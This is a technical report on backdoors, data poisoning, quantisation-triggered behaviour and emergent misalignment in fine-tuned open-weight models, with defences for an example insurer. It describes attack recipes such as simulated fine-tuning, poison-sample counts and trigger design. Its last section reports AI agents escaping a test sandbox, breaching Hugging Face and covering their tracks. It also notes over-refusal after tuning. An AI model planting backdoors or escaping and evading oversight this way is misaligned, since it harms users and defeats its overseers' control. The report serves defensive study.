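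Backdoors can survive extensive training even when nobody optimised them to withstand a specific clean task. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites an earlier Anthropic study in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove them. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) trained models from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer's command line. The largest, with 4 billion parameters, still ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger appeared. Turning a raw model into an agent usually takes more training than teaching a finished model to draft letters. The attack also succeeded more often in larger models, so results from very small models may understate the problem.

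### Dormant behaviour that fine-tuning activates

Dormant behaviour is planted in a model but appears only after the user fine-tunes or compresses it, so even a thorough test of the downloaded model would find nothing wrong. The user's own processing activates it, whereas an ordinary backdoor needs someone to supply a trigger.

An attacker creates dormant behaviour by simulating the user's fine-tuning. While preparing the model, the attacker repeatedly fine-tunes a temporary copy on a general dataset, measures how the copy behaves, and adjusts the original so that the tuned copy misbehaves while the original still acts normally. The attacker does not need access to the user's data. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich developed this method in *Watch Your Steps* (2025). They also made random changes to the weights during preparation so that the behaviour would appear after many different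 kinds of tuning.

They planted three behaviours: inserting the word "McDonald" as an advertisement, answering harmful requests and refusing ordinary questions. They then fine-tuned the altered models for 2,000 steps on public datasets of general instructions (Alpaca), programming (CodeAlpaca), mathematics (OpenMathInstruct) and medical questions (PubMedQA). The table shows the percentage of replies with the planted behaviour.

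| Behaviour and model | Before tuning | Alpaca | CodeAlpaca | OpenMathInstruct | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 11.3 | 27.5 | 48.3 |
| Advertising, Phi-2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 47.2 | 65.3 | 43.8 |
| Answering harmful requests, Llama-3.2-3B | 3.1 | 55.5 | 89.9 | 94.7 | 92.1 |
| Same test, unaltered Llama-3.2-3B | 4.4 | 11.0 | 42.7 | 24.2 | 22.5 |
| Refusing ordinary questions, Llama-3.2-1B | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 25.2 | Not tested |
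| Refusing ordinary questions, Phi-2 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 | Not tested |

The unaltered model also answered more harmful requests after tuning, so the attack accounts only for the difference between the two Llama-3.2-3B rows, which is still large. Tuning on Alpaca did not activate the advertising or the refusals, probably because the dataset's thousands of normal answers trained the model directly against them.

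In the advertising test, preparing Phi-2 this way also lowered its score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 76.3 to 66.5. Users might notice the drop if they compared the download with a clean copy, but those who saw only the altered model's score would probably think it normal for a small model.

Gloaguen and colleagues' measurements only partly support their description of the method as robust to the user's choices. In repeated tests of the advertising attack on Llama-3.2-1B, the behaviour appeared in 43.6% of replies after full fine-tuning on PubMedQA, but in 8.8% after LoRA on the same dataset and 0.2% after LoRA on CodeAlpaca. Doubling the learning rate (η in the formula above) cut the PubMedQA result to 0.6%, and dividing the rate by five cut the result to 4.8%. The behaviour largely persisted through longer training, appearing in 31.1% of replies after 10,000 steps.

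An insurer that uses LoRA would therefore have a good chance of escaping this version of the attack. However, the team varied these settings only for advertising, which was a weaker effect than the loss of safeguards. An attacker who uploads a model for anyone to download needs only some users to choose settings that let the attack work. Nobody yet knows how well the method works on larger models, because it needs so much computing power that the study was limited to 3 billion parameters.

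The team mainly recommends testing for harmful behaviour after fine-tuning, because the planted behaviour emerged within a few hundred steps. The insurer's staff would quickly notice advertisements in a quarter of their letters, but if they tested only letter quality, they would probably not notice that the model had started to answer harmful requests. Gloaguen and colleagues also showed that fine-tuning can activate a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a keyword, so a test without the keyword would miss it. Attackers can also prepare a base model so that they can later recover the user's training data from the tuned version, which is a form of data leakage.

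### Behaviour that appears after compression

Quantisation, the most common way to compress a model before deployment, stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the insurer's 8-billion-parameter model from 16 gigabytes to about 4 but rounds the weights. An attacker can prepare weights that produce normal behaviour at full precision and harmful behaviour after rounding.

Earlier attacks of this kind each worked with a single type of compression. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026), also from ETH Zurich, built models with planted behaviour designed to appear after any of 13 operations. Five were kinds of 4-bit quantisation, five were kinds of pruning, which deletes weights or whole layers, and three combined the model with another fine-tuned model. The attacker does not need to run each operation while preparing the model, because random changes to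 the weights imitate them well enough. Across four models and three behaviours, the planted behaviour appeared in at least 20% of replies in 137 of 156 tests.

The results of quantising Llama-3.1-8B depend heavily on the method. In the last column, the trigger is a short phrase that makes the model answer in Chinese.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Answered harmful requests | Inserted "McDonald" | Answered in Chinese when triggered |
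|---|---|---|---|
| Before quantisation | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| NF4 | 76% | 97% | 95% |
| FP4 | 96% | 97% | 96% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 45% | 17% | 95% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 53% | 86% | 89% |
| GGUF, Q4_K_M | 11% | 92% | 78% |

The low figure of 17% for GPTQ was due to the sample text the software used to adjust its rounding. With three other samples, the rate was at least 82%. Rounding to 8 bits changes the weights less, but it is not a reliable defence. GPTQ at 8 bits activated the same behaviour only 3% of the time, but when the researchers combined their method with an earlier quantisation attack, the rate rose to 20% with GPTQ and reached 78% with another 8-bit method.

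Zhan and colleagues did not design their attack to respond to fine-tuning, but they tested whether fine-tuning would activate it in Llama-3.1-8B. Tuning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, activated the Chinese-language backdoor at a rate of 0.93 within 100 steps, and the rate was still 0.88 after 1,500 steps. The advertising word appeared in 71% of replies after 100 steps and in 46% after 1,500. Tuning on CodeAlpaca had little effect. The backdoor's activation rate peaked at 0.14 after 200 steps and was back to zero by step 400, and the advertising word never appeared.

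The researchers do not settle why the results differ. CodeAlpaca consists of questions with normal answers, much like the examples an attacker would use to keep the original model behaving normally, so training on it may reinforce that behaviour. WikiText is continuous prose, so training on it changes the weights without teaching the model how to respond to users. If this is right, the insurer would face less risk training on pairs of claim facts and finished letters than on a folder of unstructured documents. The evidence is thin because it comes from two datasets and one model. Alpaca also consists of questions and answers, yet training on it activated the harmful replies in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests.

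These tuning tests changed all the weights but did not compress the tuned model. Most organisations would compress the model after tuning it, and it is unclear how often a quantisation attack would survive both steps. Zhan and colleagues recommend testing a model in the form in which it will run. For the insurer, this means repeating its safety tests on the merged and compressed model, even if the full-precision version has passed them.

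### Adapters, memory modules and altered copies

Organisations sometimes build on someone else's adapter, such as one that already handles legal or medical vocabulary. Even a small adapter file can hold a backdoor. Lin and colleagues planted their 100-character key entirely through LoRA, and CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a two-stage check for such adapters before deployment. This risk is another reason for the insurer to keep a third party's adapter as a separate file instead of merging it.

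Newer model designs give attackers another place to hide a backdoor. Some models have a built-in memory, a large table of learned numbers that the model looks up using short sequences of tokens. A component called a gate controls how strongly each retrieved value affects the calculation. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 180-billion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a table of about 51 billion parameters. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by changing only the memory and the parts connected to it.

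In a toy model with 14.2 million parameters, the trigger worked 96.6% of the time, and the same behaviour appeared in 0.1% of matching inputs without the trigger. When the researchers replaced the retrieved values with clean ones, the success rate fell to 0.15%, which confirmed that the backdoor worked through the memory. The attack was less reliable on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The trigger led the model to comply with 50.4% of harmful requests from one standard test set and 60.0% from another. Without the trigger, it complied with less than 1% of the requests in either set.

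Fogel and colleagues call the backdoor persistent because it remains after someone saves and reloads the model, but they did not test whether it survives fine-tuning. It might well survive LoRA, because teams usually attach adapters to the model's main matrices and leave a lookup table untouched. The attack alters the model's weight files, so comparing their hashes with the publisher's would reveal it, though checking only the main matrices would not.

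Attackers can also upload a complete altered model. The security company ProjectDiscovery demonstrated this in *How abliterated models can get you pwned* (October 2026) by backdooring a 7-billion-parameter model and connecting it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a trigger phrase appeared, the model used the agent to send the project's passwords and keys to an outsider. slabb, in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, puts the cost of making the model at under $50. A month later, Microsoft researchers warned in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code.

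ProjectDiscovery's title refers to "abliterated" models, a kind of uncensored model, because wanting one is the most common reason people download altered weights without checking them. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names in November 2026. Some had millions of downloads, and individuals uploaded most of them. Every abliterated model differs from its original by design, so a hash comparison cannot show whether the uploader changed anything else. The same is true of any fine-tuned model from a third party, including one made for insurance.

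### Laboratory demonstrations and evidence from use

In all of these experiments, researchers planted the backdoors themselves. The criminals behind the Mir2k models and the fake Privacy Filter relied on programs, scripts and chat templates instead of trained weights. Malware is simpler for stealing passwords because it works as soon as a victim runs it. A trained backdoor is useful to an attacker only if someone deploys the model, connects it to something valuable and gives it the trigger.

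The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist. Hub scanners mostly look for malicious code, and a backdoor that is never triggered causes no symptoms for a victim to report. Backdoors are also becoming easier to plant. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Bagchi (2026) asked Claude agents to backdoor models that process both images and text. The agents edited the weights directly, without any training, and the trigger then worked 93% to 100% of the time on content-moderation tasks. Attackers no longer need much expertise in machine learning, so cases may become more common.

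The risk is probably lowest for official releases from well-known publishers, because they have reputations to protect and many outside researchers examine their models. Much of the concern about these releases focuses on Chinese publishers, because Chinese open-weight models are among the best available and the Chinese government has legal power over the companies that make them. A researcher writing for Origin looked for public evidence that a state had supplied its AI companies with a ready-made backdoor and found none.

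Models from China are subject to another, documented kind of government influence. Rules from 2023 require generative AI to uphold "Core Socialist Values". Developers submit lists of blocked keywords and test questions, and regulators test the model before its release. The resulting behaviour is part of the weights, so it comes with the download. These political restrictions are very different from a hidden command that steals passwords, but they show that a government can shape what a model does before foreign companies receive it.

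The closest thing to evidence of harmful hidden behaviour in an official release is a report on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model consistently wrote less secure code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one. Its code was 19% more likely to be hackable when the request mentioned a US defence contractor. This resembles a backdoor because the context changes the quality of the code without any warning to the user.

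It does not show that anyone planted the difference. A model can pick up associations between countries and code from its training text, or as an unintended result of political training. Running the same test on American and European models, using the names of several countries, would help separate these explanations. The effect is also small compared with the laboratory backdoors, many of which worked more than 90% of the time, although an attacker trying to avoid detection might choose a small effect.

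A publisher could also release a backdoored model without knowing it. Zhang's attack needed only poisoned text in the data used to train the original model. Publishers in every country collect much of that data from the public web, so a publisher's nationality is a poor guide to this risk. The backdoor still worked some of the time when 0.0005% of the data was poisoned. In a collection of one trillion tokens, that would be 5 million tokens, or about 10,000 pages of 500 tokens each.

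An organisation can check for differences like the one in Qwen3-Coder without determining whether anyone intended them. The insurer could give its tuned model the same claims under its own name, a competitor's name and no name, then compare the letters it writes. This would test the contexts in which the model will be used every day, but it would not find an arbitrary trigger phrase.

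## What the training data can do: planted examples and weakened safeguards

Fine-tuning can make a safe base model unsafe. It fits the model to the training data, including any examples an attacker planted. Training on ordinary data can also unintentionally weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests.

### How outsiders write into internal data

Outsiders write much of the text that an organisation regards as internal. The risk depends on which part of a training example they write. Fine-tuning usually teaches the model to produce the reply, not the input. A customer whose email appears only in the input can therefore supply a trigger, but the insurer's staff still write the letter that the model learns to imitate. This protection disappears when a team trains on whole email threads or wiki pages, because the model then learns to reproduce every token.

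| Source | Who can write to it | What the writer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Customer emails | Anyone who knows the address | The input, and any passage that staff quote in the reply |
| Support tickets | Customers, support staff and automated systems | The input, or everything if the team trains on whole threads |
| Internal wikis | Most employees and some contractors | Every token of the pages they edit |
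| Code contributions | Employees, and the public if the project is open source | Every token of the code they add |
| Labelling contractors | The contractor's staff | The reply, and sometimes the input |
| Public datasets mixed in | The uploader and earlier contributors | Both input and reply |
| Text generated by another model | Whoever controls that model or its instructions | The reply, often in thousands of examples |

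Contractors and public datasets are an attacker's best routes, because both can supply a trigger together with the response to it. Some datasets can also run code when software loads them, which endangers the training environment. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) names contractors as a possible route, but notes that researchers have studied its feasibility less than that of poisoning the public web.

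Text written by another model can pass on harmful behaviour through training, even if no reader would see anything wrong with the text. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made a copy of GPT-4.1 misaligned, meaning that it gave malicious or harmful answers. They had it write lists of numbers and discarded any list containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining lists could still make another model misaligned. This happens only if both models started from the same weights. The insurer would therefore be exposed if it generated practice letters with a copy of its base model that someone else had altered, but probably not if it used an unrelated model.

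### How many planted examples an attack needs

Researchers used to describe poisoning by the percentage of the data an attacker controls. Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of planted examples matters more. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. Each dataset included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

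The number of planted examples can matter more than their share of the dataset, because each one pushes the weights directly towards the attacker's behaviour and clean examples without the trigger do little to undo the backdoor. In a batch of 32, one planted example contributes 1/32 of the training step, whether the dataset holds a thousand examples or a million. Adding clean data makes training longer but doesn't remove any of those contributions.

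The 250-document result, equivalent to 0.6% of the insurer's 40,000 letters, is the wrong basis for its planning because it comes from training a model from scratch. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, more than three times the length of a claim letter, and produced a crude behaviour in a model that was still learning language. Fine-tuning starts from a finished model, uses different training settings, and often passes over the same data several times.

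Souly and colleagues therefore ran separate fine-tuning experiments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when three invented Latin-sounding words followed them. For every planted example they included a harmful request without the trigger and a refusal. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of planted examples required. The formula they fitted to the results shows how little:

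S = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^p)

Here S is the share of triggered requests on which the attack works, n is the size of the dataset and p is the number of planted examples. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives p ≈ 30 in a dataset of 1,000, 33 in one of 40,000 and 34 in one of 100,000.

The exact values are less reliable than the flat trend. The team also trained GPT-3.5-turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, to switch to German after a trigger. A similar formula for that experiment predicts a requirement of 32 to 37 examples, but the actual runs needed 50 to 90 to pass 80%. The learning rate also mattered, since raising it sixteenfold in datasets of 1,000 cut the requirement from 90 examples to 20.

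A few dozen letters is therefore a more realistic planning figure for the insurer than 250. Fifty letters would be one in 800. An attack of that size might still fail. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) poisoned 108 models using 10, 30 or 50 examples, and the attack worked at least 60% of the time in only 53 of them.

### When clean data strengthens or removes the attack

Adding clean data can change what a model learns from the rest of its training data. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained on those lists alone, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists written for other users to the training data, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained "Michael", and never otherwise.

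Their explanation is that the model learns from clean examples which feature to associate with the behaviour. Suppose the model adds a weight a for the task and a weight b for the trigger. In the planted examples the task and the trigger always occur together, so training fixes only their sum, a + b = 1. Clean examples of the same task set a = 0, so b = 1 and the trigger accounts for the whole behaviour.

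The insurer's 40,000 genuine letters could provide this contrast. An investigator who trained a test model on the suspicious batch alone might see nothing wrong, even though that batch had created a backdoor in the model trained on the full dataset. A backdoor still requires a minimum number of planted examples. In an experiment with old-fashioned bird names, 600 planted examples and 20,000 clean ones made a model adopt a nineteenth-century persona in 77.3% of replies to Michael. With 100 planted examples and the same total number of examples, the rate was 7.7%.

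The order of training also matters. When Souly and colleagues put all the planted examples at the beginning, clean fine-tuning afterwards reduced the attack's success to nearly zero by 100,000 examples. The attack worked best when the planted examples were spread evenly through the data. An organisation that knows where its examples came from could therefore train on the least trusted sources first and the most trusted last. But the evidence is mixed. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned the worked reasoning used to train a 14-billion-parameter model, and further clean training lowered the attack's success rate only from 81% to 80%.

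### Planted examples with harmless replies

The replies in a poisoned dataset need not contain anything harmful. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) took harmful requests that a model normally refuses, added a trigger word, and paired each one with the single reply "Sure". They added an equal number of harmful requests paired with refusals, then filled the rest of the dataset with ordinary instructions.

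After fine-tuning on data with more than about 50 planted examples, Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters began almost every reply with "Sure" when a harmful request contained the trigger word. In 60% to 80% of cases they went on to give the harmful answer, which was not in the fine-tuning data. Without the trigger, the 1-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers less than 15% of the time. The threshold was similar in datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and any word could act as the trigger.

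GPT-3.5-turbo, by contrast, replied "Sure" and stopped. Tan and colleagues attribute this to stronger safety training, but the comparison cannot separate that cause from others, because OpenAI does not publish how its service tunes the model. Souly and colleagues did succeed in poisoning GPT-3.5-turbo when their planted replies included harmful answers.

A filter that reads only the replies would pass every planted example, but the prompts are openly harmful, and 50 questions about weapons or fraud would look odd among claim letters. Tan and colleagues also tested a version with harmless prompts, which was better concealed but much less effective. It needed about 150 planted examples, and the 1-billion-parameter Llama answered only around 20% of harmful requests containing the trigger, compared with 5% without it.

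### Ordinary data that weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, including the refusals it learned in training, even when there is no attacker. Qi and colleagues reported this in 2023. They suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training, or that training it to be helpful might conflict with training it to refuse. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites their work and a later study for the finding that as few as 100 harmless examples can sometimes cause most of the weakening.

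More recent models have the same problem. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight models using five harmless datasets. Each LoRA run trained on 1,600 examples. The table shows the percentage of 288 harmful requests that the models answered. It separates LoRA runs in which the percentage rose by at least 10 points from those in which it did not.

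| Model | Before tuning | LoRA runs with a rise of 10 points or more | Other LoRA runs | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 34.0–59.0 (9 runs) | 0.3–1.4 (6 runs) | 53.5–84.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 23.3–33.7 (9) | 1.4–3.8 (6) | 40.6–70.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 46.2–91.7 (9) | 21.9–28.1 (6) | Not tested |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3 | 18.1–23.6 (4) | 1.7–15.3 (11) | Not tested |
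| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0 | 11.8–47.6 (10) | 0.3–8.3 (5) | Not tested |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4 | 13.2–35.8 (7) | 0.7–11.1 (8) | Not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 13.2–21.9 (9) | 0.3–1.0 (6) | Not tested |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7 | 11.1–21.9 (9) | 0.3–2.8 (6) | Not tested |

The type of data explains most of the difference. Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs on the first seven models. Dolly, another set of general instructions, did so in 18 runs, and CodeAlpaca did so in 15. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions had little effect, except that mathematics raised OLMo-2-13B's rate by 23 to 35 points. Chance also played a part, since repeating a run with a different random seed changed the result by up to 26 points.

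The insurer should not rely on its claim letters being safe to train on, even though they answer one kind of request in one format and so resemble the mathematics and medical sets more than Alpaca. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on the same mathematics problems substantially weakened the safety of Llama-3.1-8B, the model that withstood them in Cao and colleagues' tests. Mathematics training also weakened the unaltered Llama-3.2-3B in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments. Those runs lasted 2,000 steps, compared with 200 in Cao and colleagues' study, and the insurer plans 3,750.

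Some subject matter may also carry more risk. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines when a model trained to give harmless answers to harmless requests it had wrongly refused also starts answering harmful ones. An insurer's data could contain many such cases, since some claims involve arson, poisonings and assaults.

To see what tuning changes inside the model, Cao and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests using the original model's internal activations, then applied it unchanged to every tuned version. The classifier still worked almost perfectly at the last token of the request, even in models that answered most harmful requests. But at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply begins, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models with weakened refusals.

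This suggests that the model retains information about which requests are harmful, but that this information has less influence on how the reply starts. An organisation could therefore keep using a classifier from the original model to flag harmful requests after tuning. Its accuracy would be lower in practice than in the experiment, because even before tuning it performed less well on requests from sources it had not been trained on.

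### How narrow bad data changes unrelated behaviour

Emergent misalignment is a broader failure, in which training on bad examples from one narrow area changes how a model behaves in others. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice.

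Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Training on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance and car maintenance also produced it, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. They cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying 99% coherent.

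Rates vary greatly between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 bad datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. For each behaviour they calculated

Δ = (r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

where r₀ and r₁ are the rates of bad answers before and after tuning. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer became bad. The average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, but only 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Training on good replies to the same prompts produced almost no change, so the bad replies were responsible, not the subject.

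These results qualify the original finding. The insecure code dataset produced an average score of 0.00 across the eight models on Betley and colleagues' questions, although it increased discrimination. Qwen3.8-27B's design may also explain its resistance, since LoRA altered the attention component in only 16 of its 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination once. Ministral-3-14B also lost general ability, which may have inflated its score.

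An insurer is unlikely to train on entirely bad data. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples and found that misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Smaller amounts can have an effect that those tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt also told it to format its answer as a Python string. Some misalignment appeared under these conditions with as little as 5% insecure code.

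The insurer's equivalent might be a few thousand old letters in which one department misled customers about flood cover. A model trained on the full collection could behave well in general tests but badly when a prompt resembled that department's work.

### Competing explanations of emergent misalignment

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into features, many of which people can interpret. One feature was most active on the words of morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

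They infer that a base model learns to imitate many kinds of people from its original training text. Training on wrong answers strengthens the features associated with malicious or sarcastic characters, because these make wrong answers more likely. The same features then affect replies on every other subject. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) offers some support for a common mechanism, because three of the five most important attention components in its experiments were in the same places in every misaligned version.

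Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment generally grew as the model learned the narrow data better, and changing the learning schedule did not prevent it. They also trained models on human answers from a chemistry forum. The most down-voted answers caused more misalignment, but the most up-voted ones caused some too. The effect of the up-voted answers is hard to explain by malicious characters alone, and suggests that some of the damage is the ordinary weakening of safety training.

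Surface features of the data can also distort the measurements. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once. Much of this effect depended on the length of the replies, and the quick improvement disappeared when the researchers made the lengths match. The steering experiments are good evidence that the feature found at OpenAI influences GPT-4o, but they do not establish that one mechanism explains every case.

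### Defences, their costs and what they miss

Source tracking means recording, for each training example, which system it came from, who wrote each part and when it entered the dataset. If the insurer later distrusts a contractor, it can remove that contractor's examples and retrain the model. Tracking also lets the insurer limit how much any outsider contributes. The limit should be a fixed number of examples rather than a percentage, because 1% would still allow 400 letters. An attacker with several accounts could get around the limit, so related accounts need to share one.

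Restricting write access protects the dataset after collection. The insurer can give the export job sole permission to add letters, require a second person to approve changes, and freeze a hashed copy before training. These measures mostly take staff time. They stop a contractor from quietly editing approved examples but not from submitting bad ones.

Staff who read a random sample of the letters may miss every planted one. Suppose that 50 of the 40,000 letters are planted and staff read 1,000. Each planted letter has a 97.5% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance of missing all 50 is about 0.975⁵⁰, or 28%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, staff would need to read about 2,330 letters. That would take roughly two working weeks at two minutes per letter, and they would still have to recognise the planted letter as suspicious.

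Filtering software can check the whole dataset and is good at finding openly harmful text. Tan and colleagues recommend also searching for many different prompts with the same short reply, and for words that keep appearing at the end of prompts. Using several triggers together would make that search harder. Vendors that tune models for customers also screen uploads, and some attacks are designed to pass these checks. *Safety Offset Learning* describes one that encodes harmful requests and answers so that each example looks innocent, and another that trains the model to refuse harmless requests and then answer them.

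Filters also miss subtly wrong advice, which looks competent to non-experts, and the number lists from a misaligned model, which contain nothing a filter could recognise. Clarke and colleagues' results also show that filters judging examples one at a time cannot detect an effect that depends on the rest of the dataset. Source tracking is more useful in these cases because it does not depend on the content looking suspicious.

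Adding examples of refused harmful requests to the training data directly counters accidental weakening of safeguards but is a poor defence against backdoors. Souly and colleagues included such refusals in their poisoned datasets, as did Tan and colleagues, and the triggers still worked. The refusals also helped the attacker by keeping the model's behaviour normal when the trigger was absent.

Refusal examples may also make a model too cautious. Souly and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless questions that sound dangerous, and it refused 6% of them. After tuning on 1,000 ordinary examples it refused 29%, and after tuning on a set of the same size that included 100 refusals and 100 planted examples it refused 39%. Because that set contained both, the test doesn't show whether the refusals or the planted examples caused the further increase. After a similar change, an insurer's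 model might decline to write about an assault claim. *RefusalGuard* instead changes the training method to preserve the internal structure behind refusals, and reports better safety with competitive accuracy in mathematics.

Brief training on good examples can also repair a misaligned model, at least on the surface. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment caused by training on insecure code to 0.1% with 35 training steps on secure code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that this kind of repair can hide misalignment. After training on 10,000 examples of good general conversation, their models could pass the standard questions and still give misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the insecure code data.

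Testing safety after every run takes little compute compared with training. Cao and colleagues' 288 requests, with replies of up to 128 tokens, produce at most about 37,000 tokens, whereas the insurer's training processes 60 million. Because results differ so much between random seeds, a good result from last month's run is weak evidence about today's, even if the data has not changed. The insurer should test the base model too, because otherwise it cannot tell whether a harmful answer is new.

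Safety tests still miss a backdoor if they lack its trigger, and methods that search the finished model for signs of poisoning often fail when there are few planted examples. In its first run, the method in *Localize-and-Detect* correctly identified the poisoned task in 23 of the 36 models with 50 planted examples, but in only 11 of the 36 with 10. When the researchers supplied the targeted task, which a defender would not normally know, the method detected 64 of all 108 poisoned models, including 49 of the 53 in which the attack worked at least 60% of the time. Source records can make testing more precise. If the insurer knows which letters came from a new contractor or a troubled department, it can write test prompts in the same style and on the same subjects as those letters, where conditional misalignment is most likely to appear.

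## The training environment: data loaders, libraries and credentials

Opening a dataset can run an attacker's code, even if nobody trains a model on the data. On the insurer's training machine, that code could access the claim letters, the weights and the storage keys. Attackers can also get in through libraries, because a team that always installs the newest versions regularly runs code that few people have had time to check.

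Attackers want the computing power as well as the data. In October 2026, criminals stole cloud credentials through LiteLLM, an AI library, then tested the Amazon accounts to see which AI models each could use. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that this matched LLMjacking, in which criminals run AI services on other people's accounts and leave them with the bill.

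### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Hugging Face runs a service that displays the first rows of datasets people upload. Programs called workers open these files automatically, no matter who uploaded them. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, an intruder used malicious datasets to break into the company's production systems through these workers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to a system of autonomous AI agents, but the company could not identify the model behind them.

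On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, after making them less likely to refuse such requests. The models escaped their isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied it with packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the tasks and broke in to get them.

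In the first leak, an agent uploaded a dataset on 11 July in HDF5, a format for numerical data. An HDF5 file can refer to another file on the same computer for some of its contents. The agent used this feature to point to the worker's own files, and the service returned their contents as if they were rows of data. This did not involve running any code. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the contents included the worker's environment variables, named settings where programs often keep passwords. These variables contained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems.

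Later that day, an agent used a different feature to run commands. Some datasets come with a reference file that lists where each piece of data is stored, and this file can contain a template. Hugging Face's loader ran the template without a sandbox, and so ran a command the agent had put in it. The agents then installed a program to control the workers remotely, and eventually ran code on 41 workers.

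In its first announcement, Hugging Face described both features as ways to run code. In its technical timeline of 27 July, which the security company Elastic summarises, it clarified that the HDF5 file disclosed local files but did not run code. A company that checks only whether its loader can run code would miss this kind of leak.

Each worker ran in a container on a larger machine, called a node, and groups of nodes formed clusters. On the evening of 11 July, an agent took full control of one node. Around midnight, it used the worker's service account, an identity for a program rather than a person, to read a secret for the tool that managed access to Hugging Face's clusters. With this secret, the agent listed about 54 destinations and gained administrator-level access to the inventory of one cluster. Early the next day, agents created a container with access to the underlying machine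 in another cluster. In under 13 hours, they had gone from running code on one worker to controlling machines in several clusters.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions that Hugging Face reconstructed for each day.

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up remote control |
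| 10 July | 1,135 | Gathering information |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Moving through clusters and networks |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Removing data, keeping access and covering tracks |

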